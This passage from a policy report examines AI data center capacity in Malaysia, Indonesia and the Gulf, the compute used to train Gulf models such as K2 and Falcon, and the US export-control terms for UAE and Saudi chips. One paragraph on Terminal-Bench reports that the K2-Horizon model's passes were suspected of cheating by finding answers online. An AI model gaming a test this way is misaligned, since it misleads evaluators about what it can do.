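Baxtel's *Malaysia Data Center Market*, a trade directory, lists 292 megawatts in operation for Bridge Data Centres, 227 for DayOne, 150 for Princeton Digital Group and 100 for Google. These four total about 770 megawatts, so the industry estimate of 1.4 gigawatts for the whole country is plausible.

Forecast capacity is also well below approved capacity. Zulkifli (2026), in *Kapasiti pusat data Malaysia dijangka melonjak*, reported in September that operating capacity could nearly quadruple. From 1.4 gigawatts, that would be about 5.5 gigawatts, less than half of the capacity with secured electricity.

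Counts of Malaysia's data centers vary by source. The research firm BMI counts 125 running and 26 under construction, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *马国去年至今批准建设27个数据中心*. BMI's count probably includes older or smaller sites that are not among the government's 117. A separate government task force has approved 27 projects since February 2025, worth 226 billion ringgit (about $55 billion). Only one was operating when *27 Data Centre Projects Worth RM225.97 Billion Approved In Malaysia* (2026) was published.

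Operators have good reasons to reserve more power than they need. Investment and trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani says some book supply they may not use for one to three years, and he now wants them to pay for what they leave unused, according to Malaysiakini's *政府将立法监管数据中心，研究取缔管制晶片再出口* (2026). In The Straits Times' *Sudden chill amid a boom*, a former data center project manager says operators reserve extra power to lock in a price, with half the capacity reserved for Chinese customers. He thinks up to half of the future capacity under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen" because of the November American rules. He is one anonymous source, but the incentive he describes fits the minister's complaint.

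The most important Malaysian site is DayOne's Nusajaya campus in Johor. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* estimates its IT power at 473 megawatts and its chips at 584,000 H100-equivalents. The campus is already operating and, if the estimate is right, is more than twice as large as the first phase of Stargate UAE.

The estimate may be too high. Epoch AI's last image dates from March 2026, when four of the ten buildings it counts were unfinished. The estimate assumes that these four, which account for about half of the 584,000, reached full capacity by October. DayOne, the operator, also gives a lower figure in *Green Malaysia Data Center*: 390 megawatts for Nusajaya and a second Johor campus combined, although that page may not include the newest buildings.

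The largest uncertainty is what hardware the buildings contain. Epoch AI does not know who owns the chips and infers their number partly from the cooling equipment on site. A source close to DayOne told The Straits Times that TikTok accounts for just under 40 percent of the company's 2.3 gigawatts of customer bookings and uses its space for CPUs. If 40 percent of the Nusajaya campus held CPU servers, the estimate would fall to about 350,000 H100-equivalents, which is still more than Epoch AI expects in Abu Dhabi this month.

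More capacity built specifically for AI is coming. *OpenAI Expands in Malaysia* (Gonzales, 2026) describes two planned data centers that will use Vera Rubin chips.

### Indonesia, Qatar, Thailand and Brazil

Indonesia has one sizeable AI site. Epoch AI's *Oracle Batam* puts it at 72 megawatts and 84,000 H100-equivalents, and counts it as operational. Epoch AI again inferred the total from cooling equipment, but it also had company disclosures, and the site's owner is known to be the American cloud company Oracle.

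The other three have little computing capacity to count so far. Blackridge Research's *Top 5 New Data Center Projects Middle East 2026* lists Qatar's joint venture with Brookfield as a landmark project, but committed money does not show how much capacity exists. Epoch AI's mid-2026 list of large AI sites included none in Qatar, Thailand, Brazil or Saudi Arabia. The list uses a lower size threshold outside the United States, so a big AI cluster in any of these countries would have had a fair chance of appearing. It includes planned sites only after construction has started, however, and Epoch AI estimated that its data covered only 26 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in March 2026. Smaller sites are the hardest to find.

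### The largest American sites

According to Epoch AI's latest figures, the largest known AI data center is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with 1,246 megawatts of IT power and 1,475,000 H100-equivalents. Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which serves Anthropic, has 1,037 megawatts. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has 824 megawatts but more computing power than New Carlisle, at about 1,019,000 H100-equivalents, because its chips do more computation per megawatt.

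Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Its list of past records shows how far behind the hosts are. Nusajaya, at 584,000 H100-equivalents, would have been the largest in the world until March 2026, but Epoch AI thinks it reached that size about six months later. The first phase of Stargate UAE, at 253,000, would have been the largest until June 2025, so it will open about eighteen months behind the frontier.

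The gap may not close. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists a Microsoft site in Wisconsin that reaches 2,263 megawatts in 2028. The fifth-largest planned site reaches 1,531 megawatts, so Stargate UAE would not make the top five even at a full gigawatt. A completed 5-gigawatt campus would be more than twice the size of any site on the list, but Epoch AI does not count it because most of it is only a plan.

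All of these figures are estimates. Epoch AI says its figure for IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. For Nusajaya, that range is about 340 to 660 megawatts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* uses the same kind of evidence to check company announcements, and Khazna's Ajman site is one of its two cases. Satellite images show construction and cooling well, but not whether a finished hall contains AI chips.

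### What 35,000 chips could train

In 2025 the United States approved sales to G42 and Humain of up to 35,000 GB300 chips each, or the equivalent. A short formula shows what a cluster of that size could do:

training compute = chips × speed per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds.

Nvidia advertises about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second for a GB300 at 16-bit precision. That figure assumes that the chip can skip calculations involving zeros, which training rarely allows, so 2.5 × 10¹⁵ is more realistic. An average of 35 percent of that speed is slightly more cautious than the 40 percent assumed earlier for H100s. Ninety days contain 7.8 million seconds. The result is

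35,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations.

The share of peak performance that the chips achieve is the least certain input. At 25 percent the result falls to 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations, and at 50 percent it rises to 3.4 × 10²⁶. Developers who train partly with 8-bit numbers can get up to twice as many operations from the same chips, although each operation is less precise.

Epoch AI has estimated that Grok 4, a leading model of July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. The 35,000 GB300s could do about half of that in ninety days and all of it in a little over six months. Developers seldom publish such figures, and estimates for 2026 models are rougher still. The largest site has grown about fivefold since mid-2025. If training runs have grown at the same pace, a frontier run now takes around 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations, ten times what the 35,000 chips could do in ninety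 days.

The table applies the same assumptions to whole sites, as if each devoted all its chips to one run.

| Site | Status | H100-equivalents | Operations in 90 days | Days to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, United States | Running | 1,475,000 | 4.0 × 10²⁷ | 2 |
| Stargate Abilene, United States | Running | 1,019,000 | 2.8 × 10²⁷ | 3 |
| DayOne Nusajaya, Malaysia | Running, chips uncertain | 584,000 | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 6 |
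| Stargate UAE, first 200 MW | Due December 2026 | 253,000 | 6.9 × 10²⁶ | 13 |
| 35,000 GB300 chips | Example | 87,500 | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 38 |
| Oracle Batam, Indonesia | Running | 84,000 | 2.3 × 10²⁶ | 39 |
| du's B300 cluster, Dubai | Running | 14,000 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 236 |

Assuming that one training run gets the whole site is generous, especially for Nusajaya. A data center with several customers may divide its halls among them, with no fast network connecting the halls. In that case, a restricted developer could use only the chips that one customer could rent and connect.

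On these figures, no host could today complete a frontier run of 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations in ninety days. Nusajaya would need almost five months even if one developer had every chip. But the proposed limits are much lower. The 35,000 chips would pass the 10²⁵ operations in the Sanders and Casar bill in under four days, and the 10²⁴ in the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues in about nine hours. Even du's 13-megawatt cluster in Dubai could reach 10²⁵ in less than a month.

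## Who uses the hosts' chips and what models have been trained there

Information on how the hosts' chips are actually used comes from technical papers in which developers explain how they trained a model and from announcements by companies that rent space. Neither source contains a clear case of a frontier-sized training run in a host country.

### How big the Gulf's own models are

Most of the large-model work in the host countries happens at two state-backed organizations in Abu Dhabi. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) makes the Falcon models, and the Institute of Foundation Models, part of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), makes the K2 models.

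A rough formula gives the computation behind a model when its developer publishes the size and the amount of training text:

training operations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × training tokens.

A token is a word or a piece of one. For each token, every weight in use requires about two operations to make the prediction and four more to work out the correction. Some models, called *mixtures of experts*, use only a fraction of their weights on any one token, so only that fraction counts.

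The table applies the formula to the largest models with published figures. TII gave the Falcon figures when it released the model, and the K2 figures come from the technical reports *K2-V2* (2025) and *K2-Horizon* (2026). The results exclude later reinforcement learning and any work the developers discarded.

| Model | Released | Weights used per token | Training tokens | Operations | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
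| Falcon 180B | September 2023 | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | Up to 4,096 Nvidia A100s |
| K2-V2 | December 2025 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | About 3,200 Nvidia H200s |
| K2-Horizon 32B | September 2026 | 32 billion | 24 trillion | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | H200s |
| K2-Horizon 375B | September 2026 | 24 billion | 17 trillion | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | H200s |

The chip count for K2-V2 is inferred from its batch layout, in which each of 400 groups of eight chips handles three of the 1,200 text sequences in a batch.

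All four runs took between 2 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁴ operations, and the newest flagship, K2-Horizon 375B, took the fewest. If a frontier run now takes around 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations, as estimated above, K2-Horizon took about a thousandth of that. The gap used to be much smaller. Falcon 180B took roughly a fifth of the operations Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, released the same year.

A shortage of chips does not fully explain the models' small size. The six K2-Horizon models together took about 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which about 3,000 H200s could do in ninety days. The 35,000 GB300s that Washington approved for G42 in 2025 could train the flagship in less than a day, if G42 had them all and connected them in one cluster.

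A general ban could still cover these models. All four were trained with more than the 10²⁴ operations allowed in the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues, but fewer than the 10²⁵ in the Sanders and Casar bill. The treaty draft would make some of an Abu Dhabi institute's current work illegal, while a rule aimed only at the frontier would not affect the institute.

### Where the training took place

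Laboratories in host countries do not always train their models there. TII trained Falcon 180B on chips rented from Amazon's cloud service. G42 trained the first version of Jais, its Arabic model, on a supercomputer in California that it had built with the American chip company Cerebras.

It is less clear where the K2 runs took place. *K2-Horizon* describes the cluster's servers, network and scheduling software, and mentions that other users share the machines, but doesn't give the cluster's location. The institute has sites in Abu Dhabi, Paris and Silicon Valley, according to a January press release (MBZUAI, 2026).

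The K2 models are good evidence that an Emirati institution can organize and pay for a training program, but weaker evidence that the chips and engineers were in the Emirates. Location matters for a haven because the American or French government could stop work on its own territory.

### What the developers borrowed

Developers in the host countries used to build on foreign models more often than they do now. The larger early versions of ALLaM, the Saudi state's Arabic model, started from Meta's Llama 2. The first K2 Think, a reasoning model that MBZUAI and G42 released in September 2025, was built on Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its successor, released four months later, was built on K2-V2, which MBZUAI had trained from scratch. *Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence launches second edition* (2026), from the UAE's state news agency WAM, describes the successor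 as the first fully sovereign version of K2 Think.

The word "sovereign" needs some qualification, because the developers relied partly on other companies' data, models and designs. According to WAM, they added science questions from a dataset for Nvidia's Nemotron models. K2-Horizon also started from random weights, but other models wrote about 10 trillion of its pretraining tokens. The institute used Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to generate about 1.2 trillion tokens of worked solutions to some 250 million mathematics problems. It took the basic dimensions of its mid-sized models from Qwen3 and followed a design by the Chinese company DeepSeek for its flagship.

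This borrowing does not require a foreign laboratory's cooperation. Qwen3 and GPT-OSS are *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. Their developers cannot take back the copies, and a ban on new training would not remove them. But a ban could prevent the training of better models, and a program that learns from other people's models would then have less to learn from.

TII has recently worked on a smaller scale. *Falcon-H1R* (Chaabane, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) describes a reasoning model with 7 billion weights. TII fine-tuned the model from its own Falcon-H1 on 256 H100s, using step-by-step solutions generated by a "teacher" model. It competes with models two to seven times its size on mathematics and coding tests. This is useful work on efficiency, but it provides little information about running a large cluster.

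Malaysia is further from a frontier program. Its best-known effort is ILMU, YTL's model for Malay and other local needs.

### How good the models are

K2-V2 was roughly a year behind when it appeared. In the institute's own comparison, it performed better than Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, from September 2024, and close to Qwen3-235B, from April 2025.

As of September 3, the flagship K2-Horizon model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. That was 30 points above its predecessor, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026). The institute compared it with four open-weight models from about the same time and found that it ranked first or second on most tests of coding and of *agentic* work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps. It was weakest at expert-level science.

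The gap between the K2-Horizon flagship and closed American models depends on the task. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests models on command-line tasks, the flagship completed 70.2 percent, compared with 78.2 percent for GPT-5.5 and 80.4 percent for Claude Fable 5, though both American models have newer successors. The flagship's score fell to 66.9 percent when the institute excluded passes that it suspected involved cheating, such as finding the answers online. The institute reports no such correction for the American models.

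The institute also wrote a test of how well models find known errors in 200 mathematics preprints. GPT-6 Astra found 77 percent of the errors. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, found about 52 percent, and K2-Horizon's flagship found 36 percent.

David Bellamy's estimate that his institute is about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic is therefore plausible for some coding work but too generous for difficult mathematics. The new flagship took fewer operations to train than the 2023 model Falcon 180B, yet it is far more capable, mainly because of better data and methods. A limit set in operations would allow increasingly capable models as data and methods improve.

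### Could a host do it alone?

The K2 reports are the best evidence that a host institution has people who know how to keep a large training run going. Training sometimes becomes unstable, and the model's error rate suddenly jumps. The usual remedy is to resume from a saved copy, called a checkpoint. During the flagship model's pretraining, the institute's staff and monitoring software had to go back past the most recent checkpoint 40 times. At one point the software restarted the run from the same checkpoint more than 40 times before somebody chose an earlier one, which solved the problem.

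Four of the five smaller models needed at most 1.2 such rollbacks per 100,000 training steps. The flagship needed 13.8 in its first phase and 4.6 in its second. Its design was different, so size may not be the only cause. But a team that had this much trouble at 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations would probably run into new problems at a thousand times that scale.

A host would also need far more chips than the K2 models used. Gulf governments have the money for a frontier program but have mostly spent it in other ways. According to a Deloitte report cited by EnterpriseAM, the region's sovereign funds have preferred partnerships over competing directly with American and Chinese technology giants.

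The K2 releases could, however, help other developers. In The Express Tribune's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026), the institute's founder, Eric Xing, says that researchers can retrace the whole development process. The institute published 380 checkpoints, 21.6 terabytes of training data, the logs of 58 training runs and the code. A company that rented chips in a host country could start from this material instead of hiring a team to work out the process. It would have a reliable method for training a good model of moderate size, but for a frontier model it would still need to find out what changes when the cluster is a hundred times larger.

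On this evidence, the UAE could train a model above the treaty draft's limit without any foreign laboratory, but it probably could not run a frontier program on its own in 2026 or 2027.

### Who rents the machines

The hosts' foreign customers are more likely than their own institutes to have the skills for a frontier training run. The customers' plans are harder to establish, because companies are much more willing to announce partnerships than to disclose what they will run. Many announcements describe an intention to work together rather than a contract for a stated amount of capacity.

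Microsoft has the longest record of any American company in the UAE. It said in November 2025 that it was using its licensed chips there to give customers access to its own models and those of OpenAI, Anthropic and others, which is inference rather than training.

Stargate UAE will be much larger once it is running. OpenAI is the main customer, and Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank are partners. OpenAI could use the site for training or inference. Soliman tells EnterpriseAM that the Gulf is making itself part of America's computing network to serve regions that data centers in the United States cannot easily reach. That is a reason for OpenAI to run inference there, since distance from users matters for inference, but not a reason to train models there.

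The July rule lets eight American companies, including Amazon and xAI, bring chips to the UAE for their own projects without a license, though some of them might never do so.

Humain has more named customers, but most seem to be small or at an early stage. The clearest statement about use comes from Luma AI, a Californian startup that makes video-generating models. After Washington approved Humain's chip purchases in November 2025, Luma's chief executive Amit Jain told Semafor the company would start using Saudi capacity within weeks and saw the kingdom as a global center for inference. Humain had led a $900 million investment in Luma, so Luma was partly spending Humain's money. The two companies also plan to create an Arabic model together, which would involve at least some training.

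TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle* describes several deals from the opening days of the LEAP technology fair in Riyadh, which began on August 31, 2026. In one, Adobe will use Humain's machines to run a model that writes captions describing data. The captions may later help train other models, but writing them is inference. The work will run on Qualcomm accelerators, which are poorly suited to large training runs because Qualcomm designs its data center chips mainly to run trained models.

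Humain also opened a cloud service that runs on Nvidia B300 chips, and Saudi government bodies and companies already use it. Its AMD chips are working too, and The National reports that they will serve customers in Saudi Arabia and abroad. Both kinds of chip can train models, so a customer who rented enough of them would have the hardware to do so.

Humain's agreements with Microsoft and the French developer Mistral are less specific. TelecomTV describes the first as a long-term collaboration and the second as an agreement to develop sovereign AI for the kingdom and the region, without giving a capacity for either. Amazon's data center region, due to open by the end of 2026, is more definite, but it is a general cloud service where businesses can host applications, so its opening will not show how much AI hardware it contains.

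In November 2025 Humain and xAI announced plans for a 500-megawatt data center, one of the two biggest Saudi commitments. Epoch AI's mid-2026 list had no Saudi entry, so the project was probably still only planned then.

The other is the 50 megawatts in Humain's October order for an American customer, which Humain has not named. If those are all Vera Rubin chips, they would provide about 110,000 H100-equivalents, enough for roughly 3 × 10²⁶ operations in ninety days. That is above California's frontier threshold and about half the compute used to train Grok 4. The agreements for most of those chips are not yet final, and the customer has not said publicly what it wants them for.

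None of these tenants would escape American law by renting in Riyadh or Abu Dhabi. Apart from Mistral, the foreign customers named here are American companies with large businesses in the United States, and such companies are the hardest to tempt, according to the earlier calculation. The Chinese companies that rent in Malaysia differ because American rules already deny them the chips in China.

### The Gulf's stakes in American developers

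Gulf investors also fund the American companies that train frontier models. MGX, the Abu Dhabi fund, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and in February 2026 it co-led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic. Qatar's sovereign fund, QIA, has also invested in Anthropic, as have investment vehicles linked to Mubadala and to IHC, an Abu Dhabi conglomerate.

Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing, dated October 26, does not disclose how much of the company Gulf investors own. Companies must name shareholders with 5 percent or more, and no Gulf investor has reached that level. The filing mentions the Gulf only in a passage on where the company can market its securities, according to EnterpriseAM.

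Existing investors expect a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $1.75 trillion, so a fund could own shares worth more than $70 billion and still fall below the filing's disclosure threshold. Several Gulf funds might each hold a few percent, which would add up to a substantial stake, although nothing suggests that the funds vote together.

Stakes of this size give investors little formal control. At Anthropic, a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can choose a majority of the directors. A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI's board, and Elon Musk controls xAI. A minority investor could not order any of these companies to move a training run to Abu Dhabi.

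Informal influence is more plausible. In a memo to Anthropic's staff that leaked in July 2025, Amodei defended taking purely financial investment from the Gulf but conceded that the prospect of more money in later rounds gives an investor some "soft power." He expected Gulf investors to ask for other things in return and wanted the company to refuse. A stock market listing should weaken this pressure, because Anthropic could then raise money from many more investors.

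The Gulf states' stakes in American AI developers also give them a reason to follow Washington's rules, and much more to lose than a host that owned nothing in the United States would have. If Abu Dhabi hosted a training run that Washington had forbidden, it would risk its chip supply and its shares in the leading American developers, which the United States could freeze or force it to sell. G42's cloud arm, Core42, also has property in the United States. It is expanding a site in New York State from 18 to 60 megawatts, and in May it signed a lease for another 20 megawatts in Minneapolis.

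## The terms on which the United States lets the UAE and Saudi Arabia have chips

A Gulf data center can train only on the chips that Washington lets it receive. Since 2023 the US government has controlled that supply through general rules, licenses for individual companies and an agreement with the UAE. Since July 2026 it has also kept a public list of UAE buyers who need no license. Nearly all of these terms cover who may have or use the chips, and they include very little about what an approved user may train, which matters most for a haven.

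### The 2023 rule and Microsoft's license

Nvidia disclosed in August 2023 that the government had told it to get licenses for some sales to the Middle East. The October 2023 rule required any seller to get a license to send advanced chips to countries in BIS's existing groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless the country also belonged to A:5 or A:6, the groups for closer partners. The rule covered the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar because they were in D:4, the list for countries that raise concerns about missile technology, although Washington's newer concern was that chips would pass through the Gulf to China.

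The rule allowed sales with a license, but few companies got one. Microsoft was one that did. Wilkins, in *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips*, writes that Washington prohibited major exports of AI chips to the Gulf until 2025.

Microsoft (2024) announced its investment in G42 together with an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement." Despite the name, this is a contract between the two companies, which consulted both governments while drafting it. Free Malaysia Today's *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad* (2024) gives some of its terms. G42 must check who its customers are, follow American regulations as they change, and prevent Chinese companies from training AI models with Microsoft's technology. If G42 breaks the contract, Microsoft can impose financial penalties, enforce them through arbitration in London and seize G42's assets in many countries,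 so it does not depend on Emirati courts.

Washington had reasons to want such assurances. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, who chairs G42, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. A House committee had found "extensive ties" between G42 and Chinese firms involved in surveillance and military research. G42 promised to remove equipment from the Chinese telecoms company Huawei and sold its Chinese investments. But a fund that Tahnoon oversees took over those investments, according to a Bloomberg report that Axios' *Scoop* (2024) cites.

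BIS approved Microsoft's chips in September 2024. Axios' sources said the license required Microsoft to keep people from arms-embargoed (D:5) countries and anyone on the Entity List, BIS's list of restricted companies and people, out of the facility. The ban covered anyone located in China, the Chinese government and staff of any organization headquartered there. The license also prohibited using the facility to train models for people from D:5 countries. This training condition depends on who the customer is and doesn't limit the size or type of model.

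Under the Biden-era licenses, Microsoft brought the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s, the H100's predecessor, into the UAE. New licenses in September 2025 allowed the equivalent of 60,400 more. An A100 has about a third of an H100's speed, so the total equals about 26,000 H100s. A single cluster of that size could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in just under four months, but Microsoft says its chips are in data centers across the country.

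### The Diffusion Rule and its control on model weights

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a license to export advanced chips to any country. Most countries, including the Gulf states, would have faced a cap of about 50,000 H100s through 2027, not counting purchases under special authorizations for data center operators.

The rule would also have required a license to export the unpublished weights of a model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. A companion provision extended American law to some weights that developers produced abroad with American chips. A company that trained such a model in Abu Dhabi on Nvidia hardware might therefore have needed permission to send the weights to another country, though the training run itself would have remained legal.

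On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It formally repealed the rule in November 2026, and the control on weights ended with it, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes.

### The 2025 agreement and the first large licenses

Two days after BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule, the American and Emirati governments announced the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. According to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025), the United States would support the Abu Dhabi campus, the two governments would make it easier for Emirati funds to invest in America, and a joint working group would start within 30 days. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's statement, the campus's computing power is for large American cloud companies and approved providers,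 and the two governments would strengthen checks on customers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said American companies would operate the data centers. Neither public text sets a penalty for a breach or limits what tenants may compute.

American companies got licenses before Gulf companies did. Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025) reported in October that BIS had approved several billion dollars' worth of chips for American customers, including Oracle. On November 19, Commerce authorized G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s.

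The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* makes the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements." BIS was still discussing those requirements with the companies at the time, and it does not seem to have published them since. Soliman's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (2026) urges Commerce to publish them because chipmakers and data center operators need to know the terms before they invest on a large scale. It adds that a gigawatt of AI computing needs about 500,000 chips, so each license covers enough chips for about 7 percent of a gigawatt.

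Export license records are usually confidential, but a committee chair in Congress can release them. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms* reports that Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used this power in November 2026 to publish approvals for Chinese buyers. The Democrat who takes over the committee in January could do the same for Gulf buyers.

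One monitoring arrangement is public. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* says that G42 is piloting a "Common Operating Picture," which uses cryptography to track every workload on a cluster and lets American partners check in real time who is using the chips. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, has praised the system and called it voluntary. The public description so far comes from the two governments, and G42 runs the system. The embassy also reports that the first advanced Nvidia chips had arrived by May 2026, about six months after the approval.

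### The July 2026 rule, clause by clause

A BIS rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, changed the UAE's position when it took effect on July 10, 2026. The Federal Register has the full text, including the supplement that lists the approved buyers.

The rule takes the UAE out of D:4 and D:3 (the list for chemical and biological weapons) and puts it in A:5. Under the 2023 formula, that alone would have ended the license requirement for chips. BIS kept the requirement for the UAE, using a different method for each of its two performance classes of advanced chips. For the slower class, it named the UAE in the regulation. For the faster class, which includes the H100 and the GB300, it announced that it would keep enforcing the Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement in the UAE, since that rule had not been formally rescinded. Since November 19, the new rule on remote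 access has imposed the requirement, again with an exception for approved buyers.

A seller can skip the license only if the final recipient and every end user are *approved entities*, meaning buyers on the new list, Supplement No. 8. The supplement also lets some approved entities use License Exception STA (Strategic Trade Authorization), which covers other sensitive goods, including military items.

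| Buyer in the UAE | Advanced chips without a license | Other sensitive goods under STA | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 and Core42 | Yes | No | April 6, 2027 |
| Eight American companies and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
| MGX | No, but BIS intends to favor its applications | No | Not applicable |
| Everyone else | No | No | Not applicable |

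The approval for government agencies does not cover state-owned corporations or the agencies' contractors and grantees. The supplement names neither of the Abu Dhabi institutes that train large models. TII might count as a government agency, but a university that depends on government grants might not. The commercial company du is also not on the list, so it would need a license for chips for its planned AI park in Dubai.

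The eight American companies are Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, but not Anthropic. Each company's approval covers its subsidiaries, while the entries for G42 list only the parent, its cloud company and Core42.

The supplement sets no limit on quantity. G42's 2025 license allowed up to 35,000 chips, but since July the company has been able to buy as many as Nvidia will sell it. The April deadline gives it a reason to buy early. Government agencies, which face no deadline, could in principle build a large training cluster of their own.

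Other companies can apply to join the list. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. BIS judges each application by American security and foreign policy interests, including the applicant's ability to comply with the rules and its compliance record.

BIS mentions MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment fund, only in the preamble, where it says it "intends to favorably review" license applications for chips and servers involving MGX. This statement is not in the regulation itself, so MGX still needs a license for each transaction, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) explains.

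Approved entities remain subject to part 744 of the export regulations, which restricts certain uses, such as weapons programs, and certain users, such as companies on the Entity List. Morgan Lewis adds that sellers must also avoid any deal they know or have strong reason to believe involves a violation. However, the rule removed the UAE from D:4, which freed it from some of the controls on missile and drone projects, and it added no limits on AI uses.

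### The deadline for G42 and Core42

Under the preamble, the two Emirati companies must apply to BIS to keep their approved status if they "fail to become U.S. companies on or before April 6, 2027." The supplement, which is the binding part, ends their approval automatically on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise, and it does not mention becoming a U.S. company. Read literally, the supplement means that G42 needs a notice from BIS to keep its approval even if it becomes a U.S. company.

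The deadline is April 6, the date given in both the preamble and the supplement, which is 270 days after the rule took effect on July 10. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, a briefing by Egan, Leiter and colleagues from the law firm Skadden, gives it as April 10, probably because it counts the 270 days from the rule's publication on July 14.

BIS has not defined "U.S. company." Export control specialists told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such a condition and did not know how G42 could meet it. Incorporating in an American state might be enough, or BIS might want American investors to hold a majority. An option between these would be to put the most sensitive parts of the business under American control with a separate board. By July, Emirati officials had indicated that G42 planned to become a mostly American-owned company, according to *U.A.E. Rewarded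 With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. In September, Bloomberg reported exploratory talks about selling a majority stake.

June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the approval without restructuring G42. In EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026), she says the "gray area" will last as long as Washington sees a commercial interest and no evidence of risk. G42 also has a business reason to stay Emirati. It sells governments "sovereign AI," meaning computing under their own legal control, and American law enforcement can demand data from an American company wherever it is stored. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that becoming American would "fatally compromise" that offer.

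If G42 did become American, the UAE would be less useful as a haven. A training ban that bound American companies everywhere would cover G42's data centers and its own models, much as it would cover OpenAI's.

If the approval lapsed, G42 would keep the chips it already had. The license requirement applies to shipping chips into the UAE or transferring them within it, but not to running chips that a company already owns. The controls also cover related software and technology, so repairs and updates might become harder. A lapse would stop G42 from expanding but would probably not interrupt a three-month training run already under way.

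### Why Saudi Arabia's position is different

As of early December 2026, Saudi Arabia has no list of approved entities. Humain depends on licenses, which BIS can revise, suspend or revoke without notice.

Humain also seems to need more licenses than it is known to have. Its first delivery and the October 2026 order reported by The National total about 45,000 chips, more than the 35,000 in the 2025 approval. Most of the October chips are from the Vera Rubin generation, each about three times as fast as a GB300, so they would use up an allowance measured in GB300s sooner. But the American customer for part of that order may be getting its own license, and BIS may have approved more chips for Humain without announcing it.

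BIS could withdraw the UAE's access almost as fast as it could revoke a license, although the access looks more secure because it rests on a published regulation. Export rules are exempt from the usual requirements to publish a proposal, invite comments and delay the start date. The July rule took effect on the day BIS made it public, four days before formal publication. Withdrawing it would be more embarrassing than revoking a license, since BIS would have to publish the change and explain why a close partner had lost its status.

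License conditions also give Washington more control over chips after delivery. A buyer who needs no license has to follow only the regulations, and Supplement No. 8 does not require buyers to keep usage logs, admit inspectors or report customers. G42 presumably remains bound by the conditions on any chips it bought under its 2025 license, but the published rule does not extend them to chips it has bought since July. Morgan Lewis expects the security systems that Emirati companies built for earlier licenses to shape what Washington asks of others, though such a request would be weaker than a license condition. Humain, which has the less favorable status, may therefore be supervised more closely than G42.

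Morgan Lewis also expected the UAE rule to become a template for other partners, but so far Qatar has received terms closer to Saudi Arabia's. On November 23, 2026, Commerce announced approval for 300,000 chips, of which up to 200,000 will go to American-owned data centers in Qatar. Qai will get the rest, about three times as many chips as Humain's 2025 license allowed.

### What an approved user may train

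The published terms do not limit the size or type of model that an approved user may train. If Congress banned training runs above 10²⁵ operations on American soil, OpenAI could do such a run in Abu Dhabi, on chips it had received under the July rule, without breaking any condition in Supplement No. 8. G42 could do the same on its own chips.

The terms that mention training concern China, including those in Microsoft's 2024 license and its contract with G42. In May 2025 BIS warned companies that they might need a license if they knew their chips would train AI models for Chinese parties working on weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Neither the terms nor the warning covers a developer from an unrestricted country with a commercial purpose.

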